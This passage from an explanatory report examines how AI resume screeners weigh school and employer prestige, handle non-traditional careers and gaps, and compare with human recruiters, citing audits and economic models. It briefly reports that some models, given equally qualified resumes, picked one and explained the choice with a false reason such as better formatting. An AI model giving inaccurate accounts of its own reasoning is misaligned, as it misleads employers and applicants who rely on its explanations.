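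The third experiment compared a publication in *Nature* with one in a little-known journal that the first author edits. The journal made a difference of 1.94 points, far more than the university did. MIT's advantage over Guayaquil was 0.53 points for candidates with the obscure publication and only 0.15 for those with the *Nature* paper. A good screener should behave roughly this way, since the university's name should matter less when there is strong direct evidence of ability. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache acknowledge that it could also be a ceiling effect, because the MIT candidates with a *Nature* paper already scored close to 8.

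They also claim that scores for candidates from low-prestige universities are less consistent, which would mean more noise as well as a lower average. Their figures support this for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, but they show no difference for GPT-4o-mini, and for Gemini 2.0 Flash the scores of MIT candidates varied more. Each model also scored each combination of candidate and scenario only once, so the measure captures how much a candidate's scores varied between scenarios. That variation need not be noise, since the scenarios were as different as a scholarship and a business loan.

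Other audits reach different conclusions about whether prestige matters. Gies College of Business (2026) describes a project by Bhatnagar and colleagues in which prestige markers had no statistically significant effect on an AI screener's scores. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, found a clearer effect in 11 newer models. They asked for decisions instead of scores, and replacing credentials such as an MIT degree with less prestigious ones changed 10.9% of hiring decisions (95% interval 6.4% to 18.1%). Edits to only punctuation or a single word changed about 5% of decisions across all the fields they tested, so roughly half of the 10.9% could be noise.

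The estimate comes from only about 110 hiring decisions, ten per model. It also counts changes in both directions, so it does not show how often the more prestigious candidate won. Across all ten fields in the study, which included lending and medicine, prestige swaps changed 2% of decisions by Claude Opus 4.6 and 10% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The effect of prestige is hardest to defend when a model can judge the work itself. In *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini reviewed identical scientific papers under different affiliations and, in every field, gave lower quality scores to those listed under low-prestige universities.

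Robin has no school name to change, so the relevant comparison for people like Robin is between having a degree and having none. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had 18 models rate invented applicants for credit, jobs and housing. In all three settings, the models favored applicants with a degree, even when the stated circumstances, such as occupation, were the same.

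### Employer names

The names of past employers could carry more information than the name of a school. Dana's two firms presumably interviewed Dana, and the second may have checked references from the first, so each decision to hire Dana reflects some of what the firm learned. But if a firm recruits mainly from target schools, its name gives some of the same information as the school's name. A tool that gives separate bonuses for Dana's university and first employer may then reward the same fact twice.

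Human employers value such names highly. In *Incentivized Resume Rating*, Kessler, Low and Sullivan (2019) asked employers who recruited students at a prestigious university to rate invented resumes. They knew the resumes were invented but had a reason to answer honestly, because their ratings determined which real job seekers the researchers matched them with. According to Wharton's *Incentivized Resume Rating*, a website about the study, a prestigious internship helped white men most, and for them it was worth as much as 0.53 points of grade point average, which usually runs from 0 to 4. It is hard to see why the same internship should be stronger evidence of ability for a white man than for anyone else, unless employers believe that other candidates get such internships more easily.

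In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) tested how employer names affect a language model's hiring estimates. The researchers work for Malt, a European freelance marketplace that uses the model they tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash. They created 10,800 software developer profiles covering every combination of features such as skills, experience, daily rate and past employers, then paired each profile with 16 project descriptions. For each pair, the model estimated the developer's chance of being hired from 0 to 10.

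Experience at a large company instead of a small one raised the score by 0.04 points. A bachelor's degree instead of a master's lowered it by 0.06 points, a poor skills match by 0.7, and too little experience by 2.25. The company names varied with size (the insurer AXA is one example), so the test measures the effect of having worked for a large, well-known firm, not the effect of prestige among firms of the same size.

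When the model ranked three profiles at a time in a smaller test, employer prestige and education gained weight relative to other features, while experience and reputation on the platform lost weight. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that the model uses pedigree to separate similar candidates when it has to rank them. If so, a test that scores resumes one at a time will underestimate how much pedigree matters in a tool that compares them.

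### Whether the weight is right

Whether an effect of 0.16 or 0.04 points matters depends on how much candidates' scores differ. In the data from Hoffmann and colleagues, the standard deviation was 1.3 points. The 0.16-point hiring effect that Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache found would then be about 0.12 standard deviations. The comparison is rough because the studies used different tasks, though both included Gemini 2.0 Flash.

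Suppose a tool shortlists the top 5 percent of applicants. Applicants who are as good as the rest but get a bonus of 0.12 standard deviations would have a 6.4 percent chance of making the shortlist, more than a quarter higher than without the bonus. The employer effect of 0.04 points would raise the chance only to 5.3 percent. Hoffmann and colleagues deliberately made their profiles very different from each other. Real applicants near a cutoff are more alike, so the same bonus would change more decisions.

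A bonus of 0.12 could be too large or too small, depending on how reliable the rest of the evidence is. In the insurer's example, the justified bonus was 0.06 if that evidence had a reliability of 0.8, about half of what the tool gives, and 0.15 if it had a reliability of 0.5, slightly more than the tool gives. None of these audits measured how well anyone did the job, so they can't show whether the bonus is justified. Basu and Chakraborty classify prestige as irrelevant and therefore count every change in a decision as an error, but whether the name adds anything to the rest of the evidence is in dispute.

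There is better evidence that at least some of these tools add error through the weight they give to school and employer names. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decisions five times as often as Claude Opus 4.6 when only the prestige of a credential changed, and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave employer names a different relative weight when it ranked profiles than when it scored them. How much a name reveals about a candidate does not depend on which model reads it or on whether the prompt asks for a score or a ranking.

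An employer could check its own tool by scoring past applicants with school and employer names removed, then comparing the job performance of hires who had the same score. If those from prestigious places did no better, the tool should not score applicants higher for those names. The check is imperfect because the employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed.

Dana and Robin would do the job equally well, so even a perfectly calibrated bonus would be a mistake in their case. If the rest of their resumes scored the same, the bonus would put Dana first every time.

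## Candidates with non-traditional backgrounds

A tool that ignored every school and employer name could still get Robin's score badly wrong. Robin is self-taught, changed careers and has an eight-month gap. Any of these, like foreign credentials, makes a background non-traditional, meaning unlike those of most past hires. Nair and colleagues list such backgrounds as a source of noise in screening scores.

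Their claim could mean that tools score people like Robin too low on average, which would be a bias. It could also mean that tools score such people correctly on average but less precisely, so that some get far too many points and others far too few. Extra noise can increase a group's share of the shortlist, while a lower average only reduces it. Most of the evidence concerns averages.

### How a tool misreads an unusual career

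A model trained on past hires has few examples of rare careers. In the earlier example, 45 of the insurer's 50 data engineers had computer science degrees. Suppose the insurer uses these 50 people to estimate the average fit of engineers with and without the degree, and fit varies within each group with a standard deviation of 10 points. The estimate for a group of n people is typically off by about 10/√n points, which is 1.5 points for the 45 engineers with the degree and 4.5 for the five without it. Emelianov and colleagues give this shortage of past examples as one reason why scores may be less precise for some groups.

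This kind of error affects everyone in the group. If the five engineers without the degree happened to be weak, the model will underrate every applicant without it until somebody retrains the model. For the insurer's applicants this is a bias, although nobody could have predicted its direction. It behaves like noise only across many employers, because some will have hired unusually good self-taught engineers.

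Standardizing job titles and credentials can also misrepresent applicants. Matching systems usually extract titles, skills and education from a resume and normalize them, or convert each to a standard term (*Overview of the TalentCLEF 2026*, 2026). "Data engineer" and "shift supervisor" both have obvious standard terms, but the one for "shift supervisor" leaves out the database that Robin rebuilt in that job. A system may match a foreign diploma to a higher or lower qualification, which can help or hurt the applicant, or fail to match it, which nearly always hurts.

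*Answer to U.S. labor shortage? 'Hidden' workforce* (Harvard Gazette, 2021), an interview with Joseph Fuller, who co-wrote *Hidden Workers*, uses military veterans as an example. Employers hiring salespeople search for sales experience, but veterans describe their skills in other words.

The parser may also leave a field blank, and the result then depends on how the vendor handles blanks. Suppose experience is worth up to 10 points, the average applicant gets 6, and Robin deserves 8 but wrote the dates in a form the parser can't read. A tool that treats the blank as zero takes away all 8 points. A tool that fills in the average gives 6 points to both Robin and an applicant with unreadable dates who deserves 3, which hides the difference between them. A language model might fill in a guess, which adds noise if it changes from run to run.

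Some tools do not penalize an irregular career. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (2025) analyzes a system whose matching step ignores dates, continuity of employment, and the names of employers and schools. A varied career gives such a system more skills and jobs that might match. Robin's warehouse work could raise the score, and the gap would not lower it. The analysis traced what information could reach the matching step but did not measure scores. It also notes that a recruiter or client could still hold the gap against Robin later.

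### Filters on gaps and degrees

Many employers filter out applicants with a gap of more than six months, which excludes Robin before any scoring. Such a filter applies the same rule to everyone every time, so it contains no noise. It can still be arbitrary near its threshold, because it passes an applicant with a gap of five months and three weeks and rejects one with a gap of six months and a week, although the two-week difference has no bearing on whether either can do the job.

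In the Harvard Gazette interview, Fuller blames the way companies evaluate recruiters, who get credit for filling jobs quickly and cheaply rather than for whether the new hire becomes productive or stays. He puts the number of "hidden" workers in the United States at 27 million, including veterans, people with criminal convictions, and people who are not in work, education or training. He also says that companies with an established program for hiring such workers find them more productive and more likely to stay.

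This is weak evidence about the people filters exclude. In the favorable reports, companies describe workers they chose to hire, and they presumably chose the most promising ones. The 27 million figure is an estimate of how many people face such obstacles, not a count of people software rejected. A survey like *Hidden Workers* also cannot measure the error in anyone's score.

The case for the filters is no better. *BiasLab* (2026), a study of opinions that language models express about workplace topics, reports no known published research establishing whether people with employment gaps perform as well as others once hired. The research it cites concerns penalties, such as wages up to 31% lower for mothers returning to work. These penalties show how employers treat people with gaps, but are little evidence of how well those people work.

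### Statistical discrimination

Economists have studied the effects of unequal precision since the 1970s. They call it statistical discrimination when employers treat groups differently because of imperfect information rather than dislike. *Statistical Discrimination and Statistical Informativeness* (Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues, 2022) traces an important part of this work to Phelps (1972) and Aigner and Cain (1977). Those papers showed that two equally skilled groups can receive different average pay in a competitive labor market, even if employers care only about skill and know that the groups are equally skilled.

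Overestimates and underestimates of skill cancel out if pay simply equals estimated skill. They don't in the version that Escudé and colleagues analyze, where an employer also uses its information to assign people to tasks, and pays them what it expects them to produce. Suppose anyone produces 60 units in a routine task, while in a hard task strong engineers produce 100 and weak ones 20. Half of each group is strong. If the employer can't tell who is strong, it expects an average of 60 from the group in either task. If it can tell, it gives the hard task to the strong engineers and the routine task to the weak ones, and the group's average rises to (100 + 60)/2 = 80. The group whose skill is easier to judge therefore earns more, although both groups are equally good.

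Escudé and colleagues prove a similar result for interviews that cost the employer something. Every employer that would interview the group that is harder to assess would also interview the other group, but some employers would interview only the other group. An interview is worth its cost only if it might change the employer's decision, and an uninformative interview rarely changes it. The proof assumes that employers know which group each applicant belongs to and how informative an interview with that group would be.

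Emelianov and colleagues drop this assumption in their 2020 paper. They suppose that two groups have the same normal distribution of fit, and that scores are correct on average in both groups but noisier in one. The employer doesn't know this and selects the applicants with the highest scores. The noisier group gets more than its share of places if the employer selects fewer than half of the applicants, less if it selects more than half, and exactly its share if it selects half.

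*Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (Garg, Li and Monachou, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about selective colleges. It also assumes that skill has the same normal distribution in each group, but its model college knows how noisy each group's evidence is, removes any bias and shrinks noisier estimates further toward the mean. The group with noisier evidence then gets less than its share of places.

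### Two groups with equal fit

A single example shows both results. Fit is measured in standard deviations from the average, so that conventional and unconventional candidates both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The error variance is 0.25 for conventional candidates and 1 for unconventional ones. On the insurer's scale, the errors have standard deviations of 5 and 10 points, and the scores have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5.

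Suppose the employer applies a raw cutoff of 2, which is 70 points on the insurer's scale. The scores have a variance of 1.25 for conventional candidates and 2 for unconventional ones, so the cutoff is 2/√1.25 = 1.79 standard deviations above average for the first group and 2/√2 = 1.41 for the second. About 3.7 percent of conventional candidates and 7.9 percent of unconventional ones pass. Larger errors produce more extreme scores at both ends, but a high cutoff selects only those at the top. Many of the unconventional candidates who pass scored high partly because of errors in their favor, so their average fit is only about 1.3, compared with 2.0 for the conventional candidates who pass.

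Now suppose the employer multiplies each score by the reliability for the candidate's group and then applies a cutoff of 1.5. This multiplication is the shrinkage formula when the average is 0. A conventional candidate needs a raw score of 1.5/0.8 = 1.875 to pass, and an unconventional one needs 1.5/0.5 = 3.

| | Conventional | Unconventional |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Share passing a raw cutoff of 2 | 3.7% | 7.9% |
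| Their average fit | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Share passing a cutoff of 1.5 after shrinkage | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| Their average fit | 1.9 | 1.8 |

These two cutoffs pass different numbers of candidates. If the groups are equally large, a cutoff of about 1.26 after shrinkage passes as many candidates as the raw cutoff of 2. It passes 7.9 percent of conventional candidates and 3.7 percent of unconventional ones, the exact reverse of the rates under the raw cutoff. The same noise can therefore roughly double or halve one group's chances relative to the other's, depending on how the employer uses the scores.

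With the number of places fixed this way, shrinkage raises the average fit of those selected from 1.52 to 1.63. Selecting the same percentage from each group raises it to 1.60 without an estimate of reliability. Emelianov and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, equal percentages beat a raw ranking unless the employer selects exactly half of the candidates. When they simulated a different distribution of fit, with a larger number of exceptional candidates, equal percentages sometimes did worse than a raw ranking, but never by more than 0.1%.

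A group can have a high pass rate even when its strong candidates are less likely to pass than equally strong candidates from another group. Suppose Dana and Robin both have a fit of 75 on the insurer's scale, but the errors in Robin's score are twice as large as those in Dana's. With the raw cutoff of 70, Dana has an 84 percent chance of passing and Robin 69 percent. At a fit of 65, their chances are 16 and 31 percent. Noise thus lowers the chances of strong unconventional candidates and raises those of weaker ones. With shrinkage and the equivalent of the 1.5 cutoff, Robin needs a score of 80 and has only a 31 percent chance at a fit of 75, while Dana needs 68.75 and has an 89 percent chance. Garg and colleagues prove that this disadvantage holds for all sufficiently skilled members of the noisier group and fades only for the most exceptional.

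Decisions about Robin also depend more on luck. If both candidates have a fit of 75 and the raw cutoff is 70, two independent scorings would lead to different outcomes 43 percent of the time for Robin and 27 percent for Dana.

Garg and colleagues use their model to ask when a selector should require an extra piece of evidence, such as an admissions test. Suppose the insurer adds a certification exam with an error variance of 1 for everyone. Precision is 1 divided by the error variance, and the precisions of independent pieces of evidence add, so the exam raises precision from 4 to 5 for conventional candidates and from 1 to 2 for unconventional ones. The shares that pass the 1.5 cutoff become 5.0 and 3.3 percent. The exam helps the unconventional group more because the insurer had less information about those candidates.

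But if the insurer requires the certificate, people who don't have it cannot apply. Suppose having it is unrelated to fit, as Garg and colleagues assume about access to tests. If fewer than about half of the unconventional candidates have it, the requirement leaves the group worse off than if the exam did not exist. A degree requirement involves the same trade-off, and Robin only loses from it.

### When the groups are not equally good

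The example assumes equal fit, and nobody has established this for self-taught engineers or people with gaps. If one group's average really is lower, uncertainty hurts its able members even when a tool has no information about groups and is equally precise for both. Lazar Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, shows this by reworking the model of Aigner and Cain. When a score is the best prediction from the available data, and those data account for the difference between the groups,

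expected score = r × fit + (1 − r) × group average

where r is the share of the variation in fit that the score captures. Suppose two applicants both have a fit of 70, but one belongs to a group that averages 55 and the other to a group that averages 45. If r is 0.8, their expected scores are 67 and 65. If r is 0.5, they are 62.5 and 57.5. Worse data widen the gap between two equally good people.

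Lazar Reich found the pattern in American survey data on household finances. A model used only assets, debts and monthly income to predict who would pay their rent, mortgage and utilities two years later. Among people who did pay, those with no more than a high school education were less likely to score above the creditworthiness cutoff. Excluding education did not prevent this, because income and assets differed between the groups.

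In practice, Robin will find it hard to tell this effect apart from prejudice, because both give an able self-taught engineer a lower score than an equally able graduate. Better evidence about the individual should shrink the gap if uncertainty causes it, but not if dislike does. *JobFair* (2024), a framework for auditing gender bias in language models, uses this difference by shortening or expanding resumes. It also distinguishes bias in the level of scores from bias in their spread, and notes that few audits of language models examine spread.

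### Which case real tools resemble

Keyword counters and embedding tools typically apply one cutoff to everybody's raw score, like the employer in the model of Emelianov and colleagues. But their scores for unconventional candidates are probably too low on average as well as noisy, because a keyword counter often misses a skill that a career changer describes in unusual words and rarely credits one that the person lacks. In the two-group example, a penalty of about 5 points on the insurer's scale lowers the unconventional pass rate from 7.9 to 3.7 percent, the same as the conventional rate. An audit that compared pass rates would find no difference, although at a fit of 70 Robin would have a 30 percent chance of passing and Dana would have a 50 percent chance.

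Models trained on past hires are probably closer to the shrinkage case, because training to predict an outcome discourages extreme predictions that the data do not support. One common method, LASSO, gives a feature zero weight unless it improves predictions enough to justify including it. Features that few past hires shared often get zero weight. If Robin's main strengths are features of this kind, Robin will score close to average and be rejected when only the top 5 percent advance.

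LLM screeners might give middling grades to careers they don't recognize, which would work like shrinkage, or react strongly to unusual details, which would add noise. Finding out which would require measuring error variance for both conventional and unconventional careers, and no published study seems to have done this directly.

The experiment would not be difficult. Roy and colleagues scored each of their 210 resumes 20 times, but the resumes differed in the number of qualifications listed, not in career path. A researcher could write conventional and unconventional careers with equivalent qualifications, produce several versions of each with the same facts, and compare how much each person's scores vary. Multiple versions are essential because a model can misread an unusual job title the same way on all 20 runs. Earlier evidence on whether scores are less consistent for graduates of little-known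 universities was mixed, so the answer is not obvious.

### Audits of gaps, career changes and foreign backgrounds

Existing audits mostly measure whether something lowers a candidate's average score or chances. The evidence is fairly clear for lacking a degree, since the 18 models that Chupilkin tested favored applicants who had one. The evidence on employment gaps is thin. *BiasLab* asked ten models whether candidates with a gap perform as well as others, wording the question both positively and negatively. All ten leaned toward saying that they do, DeepSeek V3.2 least and GPT-5.2 most. These answers are a poor guide to how the models score resumes, because a model can endorse equal treatment when asked and still give a lower score to a resume with a gap.

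NYU Tandon's *Women may pay a "MOM PENALTY" when AI is used in hiring* reports a less reassuring result from a test with resumes. Researchers added details such as an absence for parental duties, a pregnancy or a political affiliation, then asked language models whether each resume suited a job category, such as teaching. Names that signaled race or gender did not bias the results, but the other details did for at least one model. Because the resumes gave parental duties as the reason for the absence, the test cannot separate a penalty for the gap from a penalty for being a parent. The models tested are also old by now.

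D'hert, El Haj and Baert (2025), in *Couldn't Care Less?*, designed an experiment that makes this distinction possible. Professional recruiters evaluated candidates with several kinds of career breaks, some for caregiving and some for other reasons. The same comparison would work for LLM screeners.

The most relevant evidence on career changers comes from *Thought Branches* (2025), which measured how individual sentences in a model's written reasoning changed its recommendation on whether to interview someone for an IT job. Sentences that described the candidate as overqualified were among those that most strongly pushed the model toward "no". Sentences that mentioned something unrelated to the job, even something harmless such as being bilingual, also lowered the candidate's chances. A career changer's resume is full of such material. If a model remarks on Robin's years of supervising warehouse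 shifts, the remark may count against Robin, even though the experience doesn't make Robin a worse engineer. The study did not test whether deleting the unrelated job from the resume would change the recommendation.

There seems to be no audit of how current models treat foreign credentials on resumes, apart from the comparisons of university names. The closest evidence comes from interviews. In *Invisible Filters* (2025), language models scored Indian interview transcripts significantly lower than British ones on all four measures, including hireability, after the researchers had replaced names and cities with placeholders. Without an independent measure of how good the candidates were, the study can't show how much of this difference in average scores was error.

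### A bonus for uncertain candidates

If a tool is unsure about people like Robin because the employer has rarely interviewed any, the employer could interview some and find out. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) built a screening algorithm on this idea. They used 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company rejected 95% of applicants based on their resumes and hired about 10% of those it interviewed.

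They compared two algorithms. A conventional one, which used LASSO, predicted each applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed and picked the highest. The other added a bonus to the prediction:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

The uncertainty is larger for applicants whose features are far from the average and vary little in the training data. Suppose the insurer has interviewed 50 people, five of them self-taught, and self-teaching is the only feature. A self-taught applicant then gets a bonus nine times as large as anyone else's. If the insurer had interviewed 500 people, 50 of them self-taught, both bonuses would be about two-thirds smaller, because the extra data would reduce the uncertainty. The bonus raises an uncertain score, whereas shrinkage lowers a promising but uncertain one.

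| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Estimated share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Conventional algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
| Algorithm with a bonus | 24.3% | 27% |

An estimated 27% of the applicants chosen by the algorithm with the bonus would have been hired, compared with 32% for the conventional algorithm, although a separate comparison among people the company had interviewed found no significant difference between the two. Nobody knows whether the company would have hired applicants it never interviewed, so Li and colleagues inferred this from similar applicants who were interviewed. That would overstate the algorithms' success if recruiters had noticed weaknesses that the data did not record. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, which let Li and colleagues check for this, and they found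 that stricter recruiters did not choose better candidates than lenient ones.

The results are better evidence about race and ethnicity, which the algorithms used as inputs, than about unusual careers. When Li and colleagues hid race, ethnicity and gender, the Black and Hispanic share fell from 24% to 14%, and the Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. Asian applicants had previously received small bonuses because most applicants were Asian. With that information hidden, their less common education and work histories made them stand out. So the bonus does favor unusual backgrounds, at least to the extent that the recorded features capture them. But every job in the data required a bachelor's degree, so nobody in the study had a background like Robin's.

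The algorithms also predicted whether the company would hire someone rather than how well that person would do the job. Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data. If interviewers undervalue self-taught engineers and reject them, the algorithm will learn that such engineers are poor candidates, and the bonus will disappear as the rejections accumulate.

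Even accurate interviews would solve only part of Robin's problem. If the insurer interviewed some self-taught engineers, it would learn how good they are on average, which would reduce the model's error about the whole group. The interviews would not fix a parser that files Robin's freelance years under the wrong heading.

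## Whether the tools pick better candidates, and how people compare

Errors in screening scores are a reason to distrust the software, but recruiters make errors too. A defender of the tools can argue that their scores, though noisy and sometimes biased, are still better than the judgment of a recruiter with 300 resumes and one afternoon. If so, going back to recruiters would make hiring more arbitrary. Testing this argument requires knowing how often the tools and recruiters each pick the better candidate, which is difficult because nobody can observe fit.

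### Pairs with a known answer

Researchers can avoid this difficulty by constructing the candidates themselves. Castleman and colleagues collected 186 job descriptions from the recruiting platform Greenhouse and had language models split each one into required and preferred qualifications. The models then wrote a base resume with all of the required qualifications and none of the preferred ones. Removing one to three required qualifications produced a weaker candidate, and adding one to three preferred qualifications produced a stronger one.

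The order within such a pair is the same under any sensible weighting of the qualifications. If the insurer's posting requires Python and SQL and prefers Airflow, a candidate with all three ranks above one with only Python and SQL.

Nine models compared pairs of resumes, shown in random order, and could choose one or select a tie. Two models had each written a set of resumes, and the ranges below cover both sets. The last column is a rough calculation that multiplies each model's average error rate by the share of its errors in which it chose the weaker candidate.

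| Model | Correct, one qualification apart | Correct, three apart | Chose the weaker candidate, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 0.3% |

The first column matters most for a cutoff, because many applicants for a competitive job probably differ by about one qualification. The models were correct less often when the resumes differed in a soft skill such as curiosity (81%) than in an educational credential (85%). Some of the errors are debatable, since a reader may be right to give little weight to an applicant's claim to be curious.

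### Ties and wrong choices

Llama 3.3 70B's score of 44% is lower than a coin flip would get, largely because the test counts ties as errors and this model very often rated candidates as tied. It rarely chose the weaker candidate. Llama 3.1 8B was correct more often on the closest pairs, but it chose the weaker candidate in almost one pair in five.

These errors have different consequences for the employer. After a tie, the employer knows that the software could not separate two candidates and can interview both or have someone read the resumes again. A wrong choice looks like any other ranking, so nobody has a reason to check it. Castleman and colleagues therefore argue that models in high-stakes uses should lean toward ties, even though each tie takes the employer time to resolve.

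Much of this advantage disappears if the employer's system must put every pair in order. If it breaks ties at random, half of the mistaken ties become wrong choices. Llama 3.3 70B would then put the weaker candidate first in about 18% of pairs, compared with 23% for Llama 3.1 8B and about 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Most of the nine models also picked a winner in more than 10% of the pairs with equal qualifications. Some of their explanations described the qualifications as equal but gave a false reason for the choice, such as better formatting when the two resumes were formatted similarly.

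Castleman and colleagues repeated the test with resumes that people had posted on a Reddit forum, adding and removing qualifications in the same way. On average, the share of correct choices fell by 9 percentage points and the share of mistaken ties rose by 10. GPT-5 went from 94% correct and 4% ties on the invented software engineering resumes to 87% and 13% on the real ones. The messier real resumes led to more ties, but not to more choices of the weaker candidate. They were only partly real, since a model reworded them after the changes.

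Nobody seems to have repeated this test on the successors of these 2025 models. Roy and colleagues tested four newer open-weight models on similar resumes, and two of them often missed the stronger resume, so newer models aren't necessarily more valid.

This test counts a qualification as relevant if the job description lists it, so even a perfect result would show only that a model accurately matches resumes to the job description. If the insurer reused a posting from six years ago, a model with a perfect result would still rank people by requirements that may no longer matter.

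### A field experiment with real applicants

Testing whether a tool picks people who do well requires interviewing candidates whom recruiters would have turned away. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports an experiment that did this at a large company hiring software engineers. The company had trained an algorithm on four years of applications to predict who would receive a job offer. The algorithm, an older kind of statistical model rather than an LLM, used the schools, employers, job titles, skills and frequency of other words on each resume.

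Over about a year, the algorithm scored roughly 40,000 applicants and estimated that about 800 of them had at least a 10% chance of an offer. A random half of the 800 automatically qualified for an interview. The other half went through the usual screening by experienced recruiters, who did not know the algorithm's predictions. The interviewers did not know about the experiment.

About 80% of the first group got an interview (most of the rest had withdrawn), compared with about 50% of the second. If each group had 400 people, that would be 120 extra interviews, all with candidates whom recruiters would have rejected. Cowgill divided the extra job offers by the extra interviews and found that 37% of these candidates passed, which would be about 44 people.

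They were 14% more likely to pass than candidates whom both the algorithm and the recruiters had approved, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. The results still favored the algorithm when Cowgill limited it to as many interviews as the recruiters had used.

The candidates who gained were mostly non-traditional, such as graduates of less prestigious colleges and people with no referral, no previous work experience or no past job at a competitor. Women and members of racial minorities also gained. Cowgill attributes these gains to the recruiters' inconsistency. They occasionally approved an applicant from a little-known college for no particular reason, so the data contained enough examples of such people succeeding for the algorithm to learn from.

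An algorithm can help a group while giving its members a lower score, if recruiters would lower the score more. If recruiters take ten points off for inexperience and the algorithm takes off four, inexperienced applicants are better off with the algorithm. An auditor who looked only at the algorithm's weights would conclude that it hurts them.

The experiment is strong evidence that the algorithm chose better candidates than these recruiters did, but it covers one job at one company in one location. The paper is also an unfinished draft, with placeholders where some comparisons should be. The company had trained the algorithm to predict almost exactly one of the outcomes, passing an interview, and Cowgill measured productivity crudely, by lines of code added and deleted. Random assignment covered only the 800 candidates the algorithm approved, so the experiment can't show how many good engineers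 the algorithm missed among the other 39,000.

The estimates by Li and colleagues support the same conclusion. Candidates chosen by their conventional algorithm were about three times as likely to be hired as those chosen by recruiters. Both algorithms had learned from the employer's own records, so the results may not apply to a general-purpose language model that hasn't.

### Past decisions as a standard of truth

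An easier way to evaluate a tool is to check whether it agrees with employers' past decisions. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, used about 10,000 pairs of applicants and jobs from 2023 and 2024. They counted applicants as successful if they reached a stage such as an on-site interview, an offer or a hire. The researchers compared nine language models with Match Score, a model trained on hiring data. Match Score gave a successful applicant a higher score than an unsuccessful one 85% of the time, while the language models did so 74% to 77% of the time.

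The researchers work for Eightfold, the company that makes Match Score, and the applications came from its own bias audit. If the employers saw Match Scores before they decided, the product was partly predicting its own effect on their decisions. Those decisions also contain noise and bias, so although the study shows that Match Score predicts them, it doesn't show that the product identifies better workers.

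Recruiters' own errors also limit how closely an accurate tool can agree with them. If recruiters' judgments have a reliability of 0.7 and no bias, a tool that measured fit perfectly would correlate with them at only √0.7, or about 0.84. A tool with a correlation of 0.9 would look better in the evaluation, but it could reach 0.9 only by sharing some of the recruiters' errors.

The records are least informative about rejected applicants. Suppose the insurer's recruiters interview 30% of applicants with degrees, of whom 40% pass, and 10% of self-taught applicants, of whom 50% pass. If the records show only who got an offer, the success rate is 12% for graduates and 5% for self-taught applicants. A tool trained on these records will prefer graduates, even though self-taught applicants are more likely to pass an interview, and a test on the same records will count that preference as correct.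 Cowgill's algorithm learned from records of this kind, which makes its success with non-traditional candidates more surprising.

Recording the interviews separately would reveal the 50%. But the insurer would still know nothing about the 90% of self-taught applicants it never interviewed, who may have been weaker than those it did interview.

Researchers have found partial substitutes for the missing outcomes. Cowgill used automatic interviews, and Li and colleagues compared strict and lenient recruiters. *A Brave New World of Hiring* used applicants' later success in the labor market. An AI tool's assessments predicted that success substantially better than human recruiters' did, but both were based on interviews, not resumes.

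### How consistently recruiters judge resumes

There is less evidence on recruiters' consistency than on models', partly because a recruiter who sees the same resume twice may remember it. One of the few direct tests comes from Kickresume, which sells resume tools and so benefits when applicants worry about their resumes. Six recruiters looked at the same 100 pairs of a resume and a job advertisement and answered yes or no to whether the candidate was a good match.

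The recruiters' average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.49. Kappa is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. If each recruiter approved half of the resumes, two recruiters would agree on 50% by chance, and a kappa of 0.49 means they agreed on about 75%. If they also based their decisions on normally distributed scores, the correlation between two recruiters' scores would be sin(0.49 × 90°), or about 0.70.

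This is close to the correlation of 0.72 between different models in Sunkavalli's essay data, and higher than the 0.52 that Boustanifar and Mansouri found for transcripts. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think two recruiters disagree more than two models do.

The human equivalent of rerunning a model is giving one recruiter the same resume twice, so comparing two recruiters with two runs of a model would be unfair to the recruiters. Kickresume gave recruiters the same resumes again without telling them. They consistently rejected unsuitable candidates but said yes both times to only 40% of the candidates they considered suitable. When Ul Haq and colleagues reran two OpenAI models, between 1.7% and 5.6% of the labels differed from the most common one. The gap is large, although the two measures aren't equivalent and Kickresume gives no margin of error.

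On this limited evidence, a recruiter is less consistent than a good model, and recruiters differ from each other about as much as models from different companies do. An employer who replaces ten recruiters with one model removes both the inconsistency of each recruiter and the differences between them, but then every applicant faces any mistaken preferences the model has.

Kickresume also compared the recruiters with an AI matching tool, found an average kappa of 0.45, and concluded that the tool performs about as well as recruiters. But the result shows only that the tool agreed with the recruiters almost as often as they agreed with each other. The tool and the recruiters could all be wrong about the same candidates.

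A larger experiment seems to reflect even worse on recruiters. For *Documenting Differences Between Humans and AI in High-Stakes Decisions*, Abril, Rangel and Zanoni (2025) hired 277 recruiters in Ecuador to choose between two applicants for each of ten jobs. They gave the same choices to AI agents based on GPT-4o mini and measured how often each recruiter and agent agreed with a typical AI choice. A mixture of 89% random choosers and 11% AI agents best matched the spread of the recruiters' agreement rates.

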